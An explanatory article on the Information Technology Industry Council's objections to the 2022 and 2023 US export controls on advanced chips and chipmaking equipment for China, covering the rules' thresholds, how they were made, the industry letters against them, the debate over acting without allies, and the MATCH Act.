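# The Information Technology Industry Council's criticism of the 2022 and 2023 US chip export controls on China

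## The two sets of rules and the association that criticized them

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association in Washington that lobbies for technology companies. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. It widened the restrictions a year later. ITI's two main criticisms were that export controls fail when the United States imposes them without its allies, and that they weaken the US companies that have to obey them.

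ITI had 80 member companies in 2026, according to its president, Jason Oxman. He told a House subcommittee that their work ranges from chipmaking tools and chip design to data centers and consumer electronics. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) listed Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among the members. The membership changes, so the 2022 list may have differed from this one, which dates from September 2026. Anthropic, the AI developer, quit that month because ITI had asked Congress to drop three export-control bills that Anthropic supported. An ITI spokesperson told Curi that opposing the bills was the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership".

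The members that make chips or chipmaking equipment have a commercial stake in sales to China. About three-quarters of the US chip industry's sales in 2023 were outside the United States, Oxman testified, and the industry spends an average of 20 percent of its revenue on research and development. A rule that closes part of the Chinese market reduces these companies' sales now and, on ITI's account, their research funding later. Members that mainly buy chips have a less direct interest, and Anthropic's exit suggests that such a company can even benefit from the controls.

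Three other organizations have similar names but do not speak for ITI: the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and two trade groups, the Software and Information Industry Association and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

### How a US export control works

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology and gives each entry a code and a technical description. A chip that meets the description falls under that entry, whatever its maker calls it. The entry also shows which destinations require a license, and an exporter shipping to one of them must apply to BIS unless a license exception (a standing permission for certain kinds of shipment) covers the sale.

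BIS reviews each application under a license policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses the license unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. Under a "presumption of approval", it grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts. In practice the policy often matters more than the license requirement, because the same requirement can amount to paperwork for one country and nearly a ban for another.

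BIS can also impose end-use controls, which require a license when the exporter knows that an item will be used for a particular purpose, even if the item would not otherwise need one. It also keeps an Entity List of organizations that face their own license requirements. The October 2022 rule used all of these tools, which is one reason companies found it hard to read.

### Why the government acted

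In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Existing controls mostly depended on a seller knowing that a product would end up in a weapons program. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, made that hard for sellers to know. BIS therefore controlled whole classes of technology.

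This reflected a broader change of aim. On September 16, 2022, the national security adviser, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, named computing, including chips and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade. A month later, BIS's assistant secretary for export administration, Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, applied Sullivan's thinking to export controls. Kendler credited him with the view that the United States had to move from maintaining "relative" advantages in foundational technologies such as advanced chips to keeping "as large of a lead as possible".

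Washington can let China buy better chips each year as American ones improve if it only wants to stay ahead. But if it wants the largest possible lead, it has a reason to keep the limit fixed as the technology improves, and a growing share of US companies' products will then exceed it. Kendler also told exporters that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly, to have "the least possible impact on commercial activity". Much of ITI's disagreement with BIS is about whether the controls can maximize the US lead while keeping the commercial impact that small.

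### What the October 2022 rule did

The rule added an entry to the control list, 3A090, for chips that met two thresholds. First, the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be 4,800 or more. A chip performing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reaches exactly 4,800, as does one performing 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Second, the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This rate matters because developers train large AI models on many chips at once. A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers containing such chips.

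Chips below those thresholds also needed a license if the exporter knew they were for a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet.

Exporters needed a license to send any item under US jurisdiction to a factory in China that they knew made advanced chips. The requirement applied to factories making logic chips, which do the calculating, of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or more advanced; DRAM, a computer's working memory, of 18 nanometers or less; or NAND flash, which is used for storage, with 128 layers or more. For chipmaking equipment and materials, a license was required even if the exporter did not know whether the factory made such chips. BIS also listed certain advanced chipmaking machines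 under a new entry, 3B090, and restricted items that would help China build such machines itself. Kendler described the newly listed machines as tools "only produced in the United States" and said that BIS would propose the same limits in 2023 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

Many advanced chips are made in Asia and never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule is meant to cover them. Broadly, a foreign-made chip came under US jurisdiction if it met the 3A090 thresholds, if it was made with specified US technology or software (or in a plant built around such technology), and if the seller knew it was going to China. A separate version applied to goods for Chinese supercomputers. Another applied to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and seven national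 supercomputing centers. The rule also covered Chinese-designed chips, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by having its chips made at a foreign factory that relied on US technology.

The rules required US citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone physically in the United States to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved were outside US jurisdiction. Support meant shipping such goods, facilitating the shipment or servicing the equipment. An American engineer, for example, needed a license to maintain a foreign machine in an advanced Chinese factory.

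BIS would review nearly all of these license applications under a presumption of denial. The main exception was for factories in China belonging to companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries, whose applications BIS would judge case by case. BIS also issued a temporary general license that let companies continue assembling and testing chips in China for customers elsewhere until April 7, 2023. It expected about 1,700 extra license applications a year, 1,600 of them because of the new entries for chips and computers.

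BIS called the chip control "unilateral" in the text of the rule and undertook to replace it if one of the multilateral control groups adopted its own. Kendler conceded that "multilateral controls are more effective than unilateral controls". BIS and ITI therefore agreed on the general principle from the start, but disagreed about whether to act before the allies did. The foreign direct product rule complicates the word "unilateral", since it lets one government's restriction bind factories in other countries.

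### What changed in October 2023

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released two more rules, one on chips and one on chipmaking equipment. In the chip rule, BIS (2023) said it had learned of chips that fell outside the 2022 limits but could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It had also seen reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad.

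BIS dropped the test of chip-to-chip bandwidth altogether. It kept the figure of 4,800 for calculation, with a clearer formula and a new name, total processing performance. It also added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters (counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors). A data-center chip now fell into the strictest tier if it met either of these conditions:

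- total processing performance of 4,800 or more
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more

Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip widely used to train AI models, needed a license for export to China under the 2022 rules because it met both tests. Nvidia lists it at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is above the 4,800 threshold, and the link speed is exactly at the 600 threshold.

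Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and had the same score of 4,992, but had its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. 3A090 covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without a license unless it was for a supercomputer or another restricted buyer or use. The 2023 rules dropped the link speed test, and the A800's score was then enough to bring it under control.

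Performance density addresses another way around the limit, buying more chips that are each less powerful. Suppose a designer cut the A100, which measures 826 square millimeters, in half. Each half would have a score of 2,496 and an area of 413 square millimeters. That score is well under 4,800, but the density would still be about 6.04, which would keep the half-chip in the strictest tier. Spreading the same 2,496 over the full 826 square millimeters would lower the density to about 3.02 and move the chip to a lower tier, where the seller could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needed a license. Chips scoring below 4,800 were exempt if they were not designed or marketed for data centers, which spared most consumer products.

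The license requirement for advanced chips now also extended to countries that the United States associates with national security or missile proliferation concerns, or that are under a US arms embargo, except for certain close partners. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the presumption of denial applied to the 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, and to Macau. For the others, BIS presumed approval and wanted the applications mainly to see where chips were going. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country needed a license wherever in the world it took delivery.

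The equipment rule covered more types of machines, extended the equipment controls to the other 21 embargoed countries, and narrowed and clarified the limits on US persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has kept revising the chip controls since. Its most recent rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), is aimed at overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

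### Rules that took effect before anyone could comment

A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and then issues a final version. The 2022 and 2023 rules were interim final rules, which take effect before the agency considers public comments. The 2018 export control statute allows BIS to skip the proposal stage.

Some commenters on the 2022 rule objected that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to consult industry first. BIS replied that before a reform effort some years earlier, the vast majority of its rules had also taken effect immediately, and that it had consulted its technical advisory committees in 2022. Its better argument was that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile the machines the rule was meant to keep from them. That argument is strongest for equipment, where the restrictions applied on the day of release, and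 weaker for chips, where BIS itself allowed two weeks in 2022 and about a month in 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) staggered the 2022 rule over three dates, as set out in its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It extended the comment deadline for that rule by about seven weeks. In December 2023, its notice *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added a month to the comment periods for both of that year's rules.

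| | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Release | October 7, 2022 | October 17, 2023 |
| Publication in the Federal Register | October 13, 2022 | October 25, 2023 |
| Effective date | October 7 (equipment and chip factories), October 12 (US persons), October 21 (chips and supercomputers) | Chips: November 17, 2023 (the press release gave November 16). Equipment: mostly 30 days after public inspection |
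| Original comment deadline | December 12, 2022 | December 18, 2023 |
| Extended comment deadline | January 31, 2023 | January 17, 2024 |
| Docket on regulations.gov | BIS-2022-0025 | BIS-2022-0025 (chips), BIS-2023-0016 (equipment) |

BIS counted 43 responsive comments on the 2022 rule, which raised 78 topics. It answered them in the 2023 rules, a year after the original controls took effect.

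## What ITI said and filed about the rules

No ITI statement about the chip rules from October 2022 or October 2023 has been found, and it is unclear whether ITI filed comments on either set. ITI wrote about export controls in the months before the first rule, and again in the winter of 2024–25, when BIS was preparing a worldwide rule on AI chips. Those texts give its general views but do not establish which parts of the 2022 and 2023 rules it objected to, or what changes it wanted.

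| Date | ITI text | Subject | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Filing to BIS | Cooperation with the European Union on export controls | ITI |
| September 29, 2022 | Senate testimony | Screening of US investment abroad | Rob Strayer, ITI's executive vice president of policy |
| December 20, 2024 | Letter to the White House | Planned worldwide chip rule | ITI and four other associations |
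| January 7, 2025 | Letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo | Planned worldwide chip rule | ITI |
| January 13, 2025 | Letter to President Biden | Worldwide chip rule and a planned change to other chip controls | ITI and five other associations |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 49 comments on the October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It grouped the 43 responsive comments by topic and did not name the commenters, so its replies do not show which points, if any, came from ITI. For the 2023 rules, BIS also accepted submissions marked as business confidential (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), so some of what companies told it may never have been public.

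### ITI's position before the October 2022 rule

In November 2021 BIS asked how the United States and the European Union could cooperate on export controls through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum they had set up that year. ITI's January 2022 reply was mostly about the cost of keeping up with the rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US, EU Can Use TTC to Ease Export Compliance Challenges, ITI Says* (2022). BIS had made more than 500 additions to the Entity List since 2017, and the EU had new regulations for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. ITI complained of "rapid and drastic changes" and said that companies were spending money on compliance that they could otherwise invest in new technology.

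A company with an EU license to ship a product out of Europe could still need a US license for the same shipment, because US controls also apply abroad. ITI wanted the EU and the United States, and possibly other countries, to recognize each other's licenses and exceptions. It also wanted them to hold regular confidential talks about how they classified products, since officials applying the same wording could reach different results. It asked the EU to follow the United States in dropping some licensing and reporting requirements for encrypted data.

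The filing's comments on end-use controls bear most directly on the October 2022 rule. ITI asked both governments to avoid broad end-use restrictions that do not name particular buyers. It wrote that companies check their customers, but that such checks are "ultimately not an effective mechanism" for finding the one buyer among thousands who means to misuse a product. It expected that a government would almost always have better information.

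Nine months later BIS imposed end-use controls of roughly this kind. Exporters had to consider whether a Chinese factory made advanced chips, and BIS did not publish a list of such factories. Yet BIS and ITI had both started from the premise that a seller often cannot tell what a Chinese customer will do with a product. ITI concluded that governments should name the dangerous customers. BIS did name some, but it also restricted whole classes of products for everyone in China. Companies lose more sales under product restrictions, but these are harder to evade than a list, because a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

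ITI's next text was *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (Strayer, 2022), presented to the Senate Banking Committee eight days before the rule. It discussed proposals to screen US companies' investments abroad, not chip exports, but much of its advice would apply to any restriction on technology.

Strayer accepted that protecting national security was the government's most important responsibility, and said that companies would follow rules designed for that purpose. He also pointed senators to the 2018 export control statute, which already required BIS to identify and control "emerging" and "foundational" technologies. He wanted Congress to make sure that the government had fully implemented the statute before creating new tools. These statements are hard to read as opposition to export controls in principle. BIS relied on the same statute for the October 2022 rule.

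He then asked the government to say what a new restriction was for. People had proposed investment screening to reduce US companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, to keep technology from the Chinese military, and to slow China's commercial technology. These aims call for different rules, because a measure against military use can leave alone most of the commercial trade that a measure to slow a whole industry would have to restrict. The chip controls raise the same question of purpose. Strayer quoted the phrase "American technological dynamism and innovation" from Sullivan's speech of September 16, while Kendler later took from Sullivan the aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

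Strayer recommended that the government consult industry repeatedly and create an advisory board of senior officials and company executives to propose technologies for investment restrictions. The executives would be advising on limits to their own business, so BIS would have reason to discount some of what they said, even though companies know their supply chains better than the government does.

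Strayer also asked for "clear lines", because companies take years to plan supply chains and can lose a deal to a foreign competitor while a US agency reviews it. He urged the US to coordinate with allies, using as a model its campaign against untrustworthy suppliers of 5G equipment. In that campaign, Washington gave other governments objective criteria they could apply themselves, rather than just its own conclusions.

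The October 2022 rule seems to meet these standards only in part. Its numerical thresholds for chips were about as clear as a regulation can be, but its end-use controls were much less clear. BIS also acted before US allies had agreed to matching limits. ITI may have judged the rule differently once it appeared.

### What the chip industry's own associations said

Two associations closer to the chip industry did respond on the day of release. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which says it represents 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, was mild at first. In its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), it said it understood the security goal and urged the government to implement the rules "in a targeted way" and with international partners.

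A year later SIA was blunter, saying in a statement quoted in WorldECR's *Semiconductor lobby warns against ‘overly broad’ US export controls* that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm the US industry by leading foreign customers to look elsewhere, without helping national security. The same day SEMI (2023), an association of more than 3,000 companies in the global electronics design and manufacturing supply chain, mentioned "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and said it would keep evaluating the consequences.

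SIA's request for coordination with allies resembles Strayer's in September 2022. Neither SIA nor SEMI asked BIS to withdraw the rules in these statements. SIA's tone may have hardened because BIS had just widened controls that US companies had spent a year adapting to, but the statements are too short to be sure.

### Complaints about drafting, and how BIS answered them

Exporters had trouble understanding the 2022 rule. By October 13, six days after its release, they had sent the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more than 100 questions, Kendler said at a public briefing. BIS published guidance on October 28. It covered the meaning of "facility" and the limits on what US persons could do, among other points, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Issues Guidance* (2022). BIS later extended the comment deadline to give commenters time to study the rule and benefit from its public outreach.

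The word "facility" mattered because the rule restricted shipments to facilities in China that made advanced chips. A chipmaker may make advanced chips in one building and older chips in the building next door. If the whole site counts as one facility, a US supplier needs a license to serve either building, but if each building counts separately, it needs one only for the building that makes advanced chips.

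Even after the guidance, *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which the US-China Business Council filed on January 13, still listed "facility" and "support" among the undefined terms. The council represents nearly 280 American companies that do business with China. Under the limits on US persons, "support" clearly included servicing a machine in an advanced Chinese factory, but a company might worry that it also covered a manager in the United States who approved the work.

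The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) filed its comments on the same day. It called the rule unprecedented in scope and detail, according to EMSNow's *SIA Comments*, and warned that complexity and uncertainty could lead foreign companies to design US content out of their products. ITI made the objections to "facility" and "support". It had also complained about compliance costs in January 2022 and about ambiguity that September, but those complaints concerned other rules.

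BIS fixed one of the more technical problems in October 2023. The 2022 rule applied to chips and computers listed under 3A090 and 4A090, and also to items "identified elsewhere" on the control list that matched their performance. For example, a server with encryption features could be classified under an entry for encryption products. Its code then did not show that the chip controls applied, so the exporter had to check its performance separately. Commenters called this wording confusing. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS replaced it with paragraphs ending in ".z", which mark products in other entries that also meet the chip or computer thresholds. Exporters can now see from the classification that the stricter rules apply, although companies first had to work out which of their products to reclassify.

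BIS also narrowed and reorganized the restrictions on US persons, as Kendler explained in WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*. But comments did not always lead to a looser rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) cited public comments and recent technological developments as a basis for changing the chip thresholds, a change that brought more chips under control, including Nvidia's A800.

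The industry still objected to the rulemaking process after these fixes. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at ‘All Time High,’ Chip Industry Official Says* reported in December 2023 that the semiconductor industry wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to be more open about its plans. A chip industry official, who did not speak for ITI, objected to the compressed timing and asked BIS to publish proposed rules first. In April 2024, BIS issued another interim final rule to revise and clarify both 2023 rules. BIS credited feedback from industry in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*.

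The risk of stockpiling gave BIS a good reason to act quickly, but it does not explain why exporters waited a year for BIS to replace the catch-all wording. A proposed rule would probably have exposed that problem before anyone had to comply. The critics therefore had a stronger case against the drafting than against the decision to act quickly.

### The letters against a worldwide chip rule

By late 2024 BIS was planning a much broader control that would cap the number of advanced AI chips many countries could buy, including some close US trading partners. On December 20, ITI, SIA, SIIA, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent a letter about the plan to the White House chief of staff, Jeffrey Zients, and to Sullivan. Because the letter was a joint position, ITI may not have chosen every argument in it.

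In the letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), the associations accepted the goal of protecting national security and the role of export controls in keeping technology "out of the wrong hands". They argued that country caps would push buyers in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East from US suppliers to Chinese ones. The concern about the China rules had been that foreign companies would take over US sales in China.

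The associations also doubted that the caps could work in practice. To know whether a country had reached its limit, exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors, which companies normally don't know. In the letter, the associations called some of the licensing requirements untested or unclear, and doubted that BIS had the staff and money to run a worldwide licensing system.

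On procedure, the associations objected that BIS was again preparing an interim final rule without meaningful consultation. They understood that the government had classed the rule as "not economically significant", and replied that the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold. That comparison is weak because the threshold, set by a 2023 executive order, applies to a rule's annual effect on the economy, not the value of the industry it regulates. But a worldwide cap on AI chips could easily have had an annual effect above $200 million, so the associations were probably right that the rule was economically significant.

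Several of these objections continue ITI's earlier ones. In January 2022, ITI had complained about compliance costs, and in September 2022, Strayer had asked for consultation, clear lines and attention to lost foreign sales. The objections about country caps and BIS's capacity were new and concerned the worldwide rule. The associations asked the administration to "reconsider the path forward" and work with industry, but did not propose alternative thresholds or wording.

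*Tech trade bodies caution Biden against implementing AI chip gatekeeping rule* (Data Center Dynamics, 2025) reported that ITI then wrote to Raimondo on its own. On January 7, ITI said the rule would place arbitrary constraints on US companies' sales and jeopardize US leadership in AI, according to Freifeld's *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*. BIS released the rule anyway on January 13.

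That day ITI also signed a letter to President Biden with SIA, SEMI, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council. In the National Foreign Trade Council's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), the six associations objected to the worldwide rule and to another that they expected within days. The expected rule would have tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, by changing a December 2024 interim final rule that was still open for comment. Of ITI's texts from these years, this letter is the most closely related to the China chip controls.

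The signatories objected to the "unilateral nature of the proposed controls" and called multilateral coordination "critical to the effectiveness of export controls". They asked Biden to stop BIS from publishing rules developed outside the standard process and without consulting industry. They called the rush to publish an "unprecedented abandonment" of regulatory norms, which was an exaggeration because BIS had issued the 2022 and 2023 chip rules in the same way. The timing, a week before Biden left office, was new, and it meant that officials who had not written the rules would have to deal with any mistakes in them.

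## The argument against acting without allies

ITI argues that when the US blocks a sale without its allies, a foreign competitor can make the sale instead, which is called backfilling. Suppose a Chinese factory wants a machine that lays thin films of metal on silicon wafers, and BIS refuses the US supplier a license. If a Japanese company makes a similar machine and Japan doesn't restrict it, the factory can buy that one. The US company loses the customer, perhaps for years, because factories also need parts and service for the machines they install. China still gets the capability that BIS wanted to deny it.

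Foreign suppliers can backfill lost US sales only if they have a good enough product and are free to sell it. In 2022 both conditions held for some chipmaking equipment, but they hardly held for AI chips.

*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026) gives ITI's fullest statement of the argument, well after the rules were issued. Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, presented it to the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026. He said that plurilateral controls, which a small group of supplier countries adopts together, are more effective and reduce the risk of backfilling. His main example was chipmaking equipment. He said that US companies led that market, but that competitors in allied countries could sell more to China because those countries had looser restrictions.

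According to Flynn, allied companies could sell chipmaking machines to China, even to companies on the US Entity List. These included machines for deposition (adding thin layers of material to a wafer), inspection and deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns. He said China was using DUV machines from allied companies to make AI chips and to help develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the more advanced kind. He called this "a prime example of the limited effectiveness of U.S. unilateral controls".

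Flynn then asked Washington to work with allies on "aligned plurilateral" equipment controls and to ensure that allied toolmakers were not undermining US economic security. This would require the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more. Flynn did not ask Washington to relax its own equipment controls on China. Aligned controls would help ITI's equipment-making members, which lose less business if their foreign competitors face the same limits, but BIS says it wants them too. Flynn did not say what Washington should do if the allies refuse.

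### AI chips had few foreign substitutes

In late 2022 Nvidia sold most of the chips used to train large AI models, and its closest competitor, AMD, was also American. A few companies in allied countries had designed AI chips, but none had a business comparable to Nvidia's. Chinese designers such as Biren were more obvious replacements, but Biren relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips.

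The foreign direct product rule largely kept foreign companies from replacing Nvidia in China with equally powerful chips. Advanced chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea depended on American machines, so these companies also needed a US license, wherever they had their headquarters.

The rule still needed some cooperation abroad, because BIS cannot easily inspect a factory in another country. Taiwan's government had publicly said it would support enforcement, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

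Foreign companies could still sell China chips below the thresholds, but so could Nvidia, which sold the A800 there. The 2022 chip controls gave foreign chip designers little advantage over American ones, so backfilling by allies is a weak objection to them. Flynn did not use AI chips to illustrate the objection.

SIA warned of a slower version of the problem, in which foreign companies would design US content out of their products. Many commenters on the 2022 rule made the same point to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The foreign direct product rule adds to the incentive, because a manufacturer that uses no US tools or software can avoid the rule altogether. BIS replied that its revised license policies took account of how easily a foreign product could replace the American one. But replacing American machines throughout an advanced factory would take years, so this was a long-term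 risk and would not have let another supplier take Nvidia's sales in 2022.

China could also make more AI chips at home. To do that it needed advanced factories, which used some machines from US allies.

### Chipmaking equipment had Dutch and Japanese suppliers

In 2022, US companies were the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of chipmaking equipment, including deposition, etching and process control (measurement and inspection). Dutch and Japanese companies dominated other kinds. In 2019 they had more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines, according to CSIS. The risk that foreign companies would backfill lost US sales therefore depended on the type of machine.

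It was lowest at first for the 11 types of advanced equipment that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed in October 2022. CSIS described these as machines with no foreign substitute, much as Kendler had. But one commenter told BIS that non-US manufacturers might be able to supply some of the listed equipment, and another said that one entry covered tools already available abroad for making older chips. BIS reorganized the list in 2023 and asked for comments on any changes in foreign availability.

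Even if American equipment had no substitute in 2022, the rule could have given Dutch and Japanese companies a reason to develop one. They had mostly avoided markets that US companies dominated, because entering them could cost billions of dollars in research for a small share of sales. With US companies shut out of part of the Chinese market, that research might have been profitable. CSIS estimated that China alone would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment, but that Dutch or Japanese help could have cut this to "as little as a year or two". The new suppliers might then have competed with US companies elsewhere.

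Foreign suppliers could replace lost US sales sooner for general-purpose equipment, which can make both older and advanced chips. US companies needed a license to sell this equipment to an advanced Chinese factory, but a foreign competitor such as Tokyo Electron, which makes etching machines, might not have needed one.

Flynn's lithography example supports his claim that unilateral controls are ineffective, because the DUV machines he mentioned, which the Dutch company ASML sells to China, help China make advanced chips. The example does not support the claim that US companies lose market share to allies, because no US company sells those machines. His deposition and inspection examples could support both claims, but he gave no sales figures for them.

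### The government's case for moving first

BIS did not dispute the principle. In testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2023 (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*), Kendler compared unilateral controls on widely available products to "damming half the river", a former official's phrase. By then, BIS had identified 46 emerging and foundational technologies for control under the 2018 export control statute, and 45 of them were under multilateral controls. Since BIS could evidently get agreement in many cases, it is fair to ask why it didn't wait for agreement on chips.

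On the day of the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that it had "briefed and consulted with close allies and partners". But many commenters argued that BIS should have secured allied support first, as Congress preferred. BIS replied in 2023 that the statute allowed it to act before a formal agreement when national security required it. It said it was imposing the equipment controls in anticipation of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopting them.

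The Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted the controls a year after the first rule. It decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so the wait could have been indefinite. An agreement among the few countries that make chipmaking equipment was more realistic, and Flynn later requested one.

CSIS gave two reasons for moving before even that smaller group had agreed. The first was the risk of stockpiling, which BIS had also cited, because Chinese chip companies were already buying equipment as fast as they could. The second was that Washington wanted to show allies it would bear the same kind of costs it was asking them to bear. In CSIS's account, the sales that US companies gave up made the request to allies more credible, but the companies lost those sales without knowing whether the allies would follow.

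### What the Netherlands and Japan restricted

In late January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding with Washington. People familiar with it told CSIS that it covered advanced lithography machines and included a commitment to prevent backfilling of American equipment. The governments did not publish the terms. Japan and the Netherlands issued their own rules later that year.

| Date | Country | Measure |
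|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Stopped granting licenses to export EUV machines to China |
| October 7, 2022 | United States | Equipment controls took effect |
| Late January 2023 | All three | Reached an understanding on equipment |
| July 23, 2023 | Japan | Required licenses for 23 kinds of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching |
| September 1, 2023 | Netherlands | Required licenses for the more advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment |

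Immersion machines, the most capable DUV lithography tools, print finer patterns by shining light through a film of water. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules named China, but both governments could now refuse exports to it.

The Dutch and Japanese controls are the best evidence for the US government's approach. Both countries are important suppliers, and both adopted restrictions within 11 months of the US rule. The worst outcome, in which they took over the American business, did not happen. It is less clear that the US rule caused this, because Washington had already been discussing the subject with both governments and the Dutch had stopped EUV exports three years earlier. The two governments might have agreed to more without a unilateral US rule, though probably not as quickly.

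The delay still gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile. ASML said it had Dutch licenses to keep shipping the newly restricted machines until the end of 2023. China's share of its system sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of that year to 46 percent in the third. ASML attributed much of the increase to older orders it could finally fill, so not all of it was a rush to beat the controls. But the machines reached China either way, and they can work for many years.

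The first Dutch rule also left out two older immersion lithography models. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set a "0% de minimis" level for a class of lithography equipment. A foreign-made product normally stays outside US jurisdiction if its controlled American content is below a set percentage, but under this provision any such content could bring a machine under US control. The Netherlands put the two models under its own licensing system in September 2024, again following a US move, but this time after the US had claimed authority over the ally's product.

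### Servicing and other gaps

The allied controls were narrower than the American ones, which covered listed machines and also ordinary equipment and servicing for advanced Chinese factories. A commenter pointed out to the Bureau of Industry and Security that allies had not placed similar limits on their own citizens. A Dutch or Japanese engineer might therefore service a machine at one of these factories without the license that an American needed.

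BIS responded in its October 2023 equipment rule by exempting US persons working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries from several of the restrictions on personal support, unless the company was majority-owned by a parent in China or another embargoed country. The exemption made it easier for allied companies to employ Americans, but it did not get allied governments to restrict servicing, which was the gap the commenter had described.

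The Vandenberg Coalition, which supports tighter controls, said in its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) that China had imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands and that they needed constant servicing from the Dutch company. If so, a ban on servicing could reduce the value of equipment that China bought before the export controls, which a ban on new sales cannot do. A servicing ban would also affect machines that make ordinary chips, unless governments could separate that use from making advanced chips.

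In 2026, Flynn complained that allied companies could still sell deposition and inspection equipment. This suggests that the 2023 commitment on backfilling was narrower than it first appeared, or that the allies did not fully carry it out. It is hard to tell which without the text of the understanding.

### The dispute over allied controls in late 2026

Members of Congress from both parties want to close these gaps with the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026. It would direct the commerce secretary to identify equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot make, and would ban its sale or servicing there. It would also cut off foreign equipment, servicing and technical support for all facilities of five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and Huawei, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The Office of Senator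 Ricketts (2026) called the problem "Allied Asymmetry", in which allies provide tools and servicing that US companies may not sell. Flynn's argument is similar, although Flynn did not mention the bill and told senators that Congress should not write the details of export controls into law.

In 2022 Washington restricted American companies and let allies decide whether to follow. The MATCH Act would take away much of that choice by giving allies 150 days to match the US restrictions. If they did not, Washington would impose the controls through the foreign direct product rule, which would cover ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines because they depend on some American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted that a company that kept servicing restricted machines could face fines or lose access to that technology.

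The Dutch government strongly opposes the US bill to curb ASML's sales. Its trade minister told parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). On December 2 the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and objected that it was unilateral (Reuters, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*, 2026). Dutch and European officials also argue that it would speed up China's development of competing technology.

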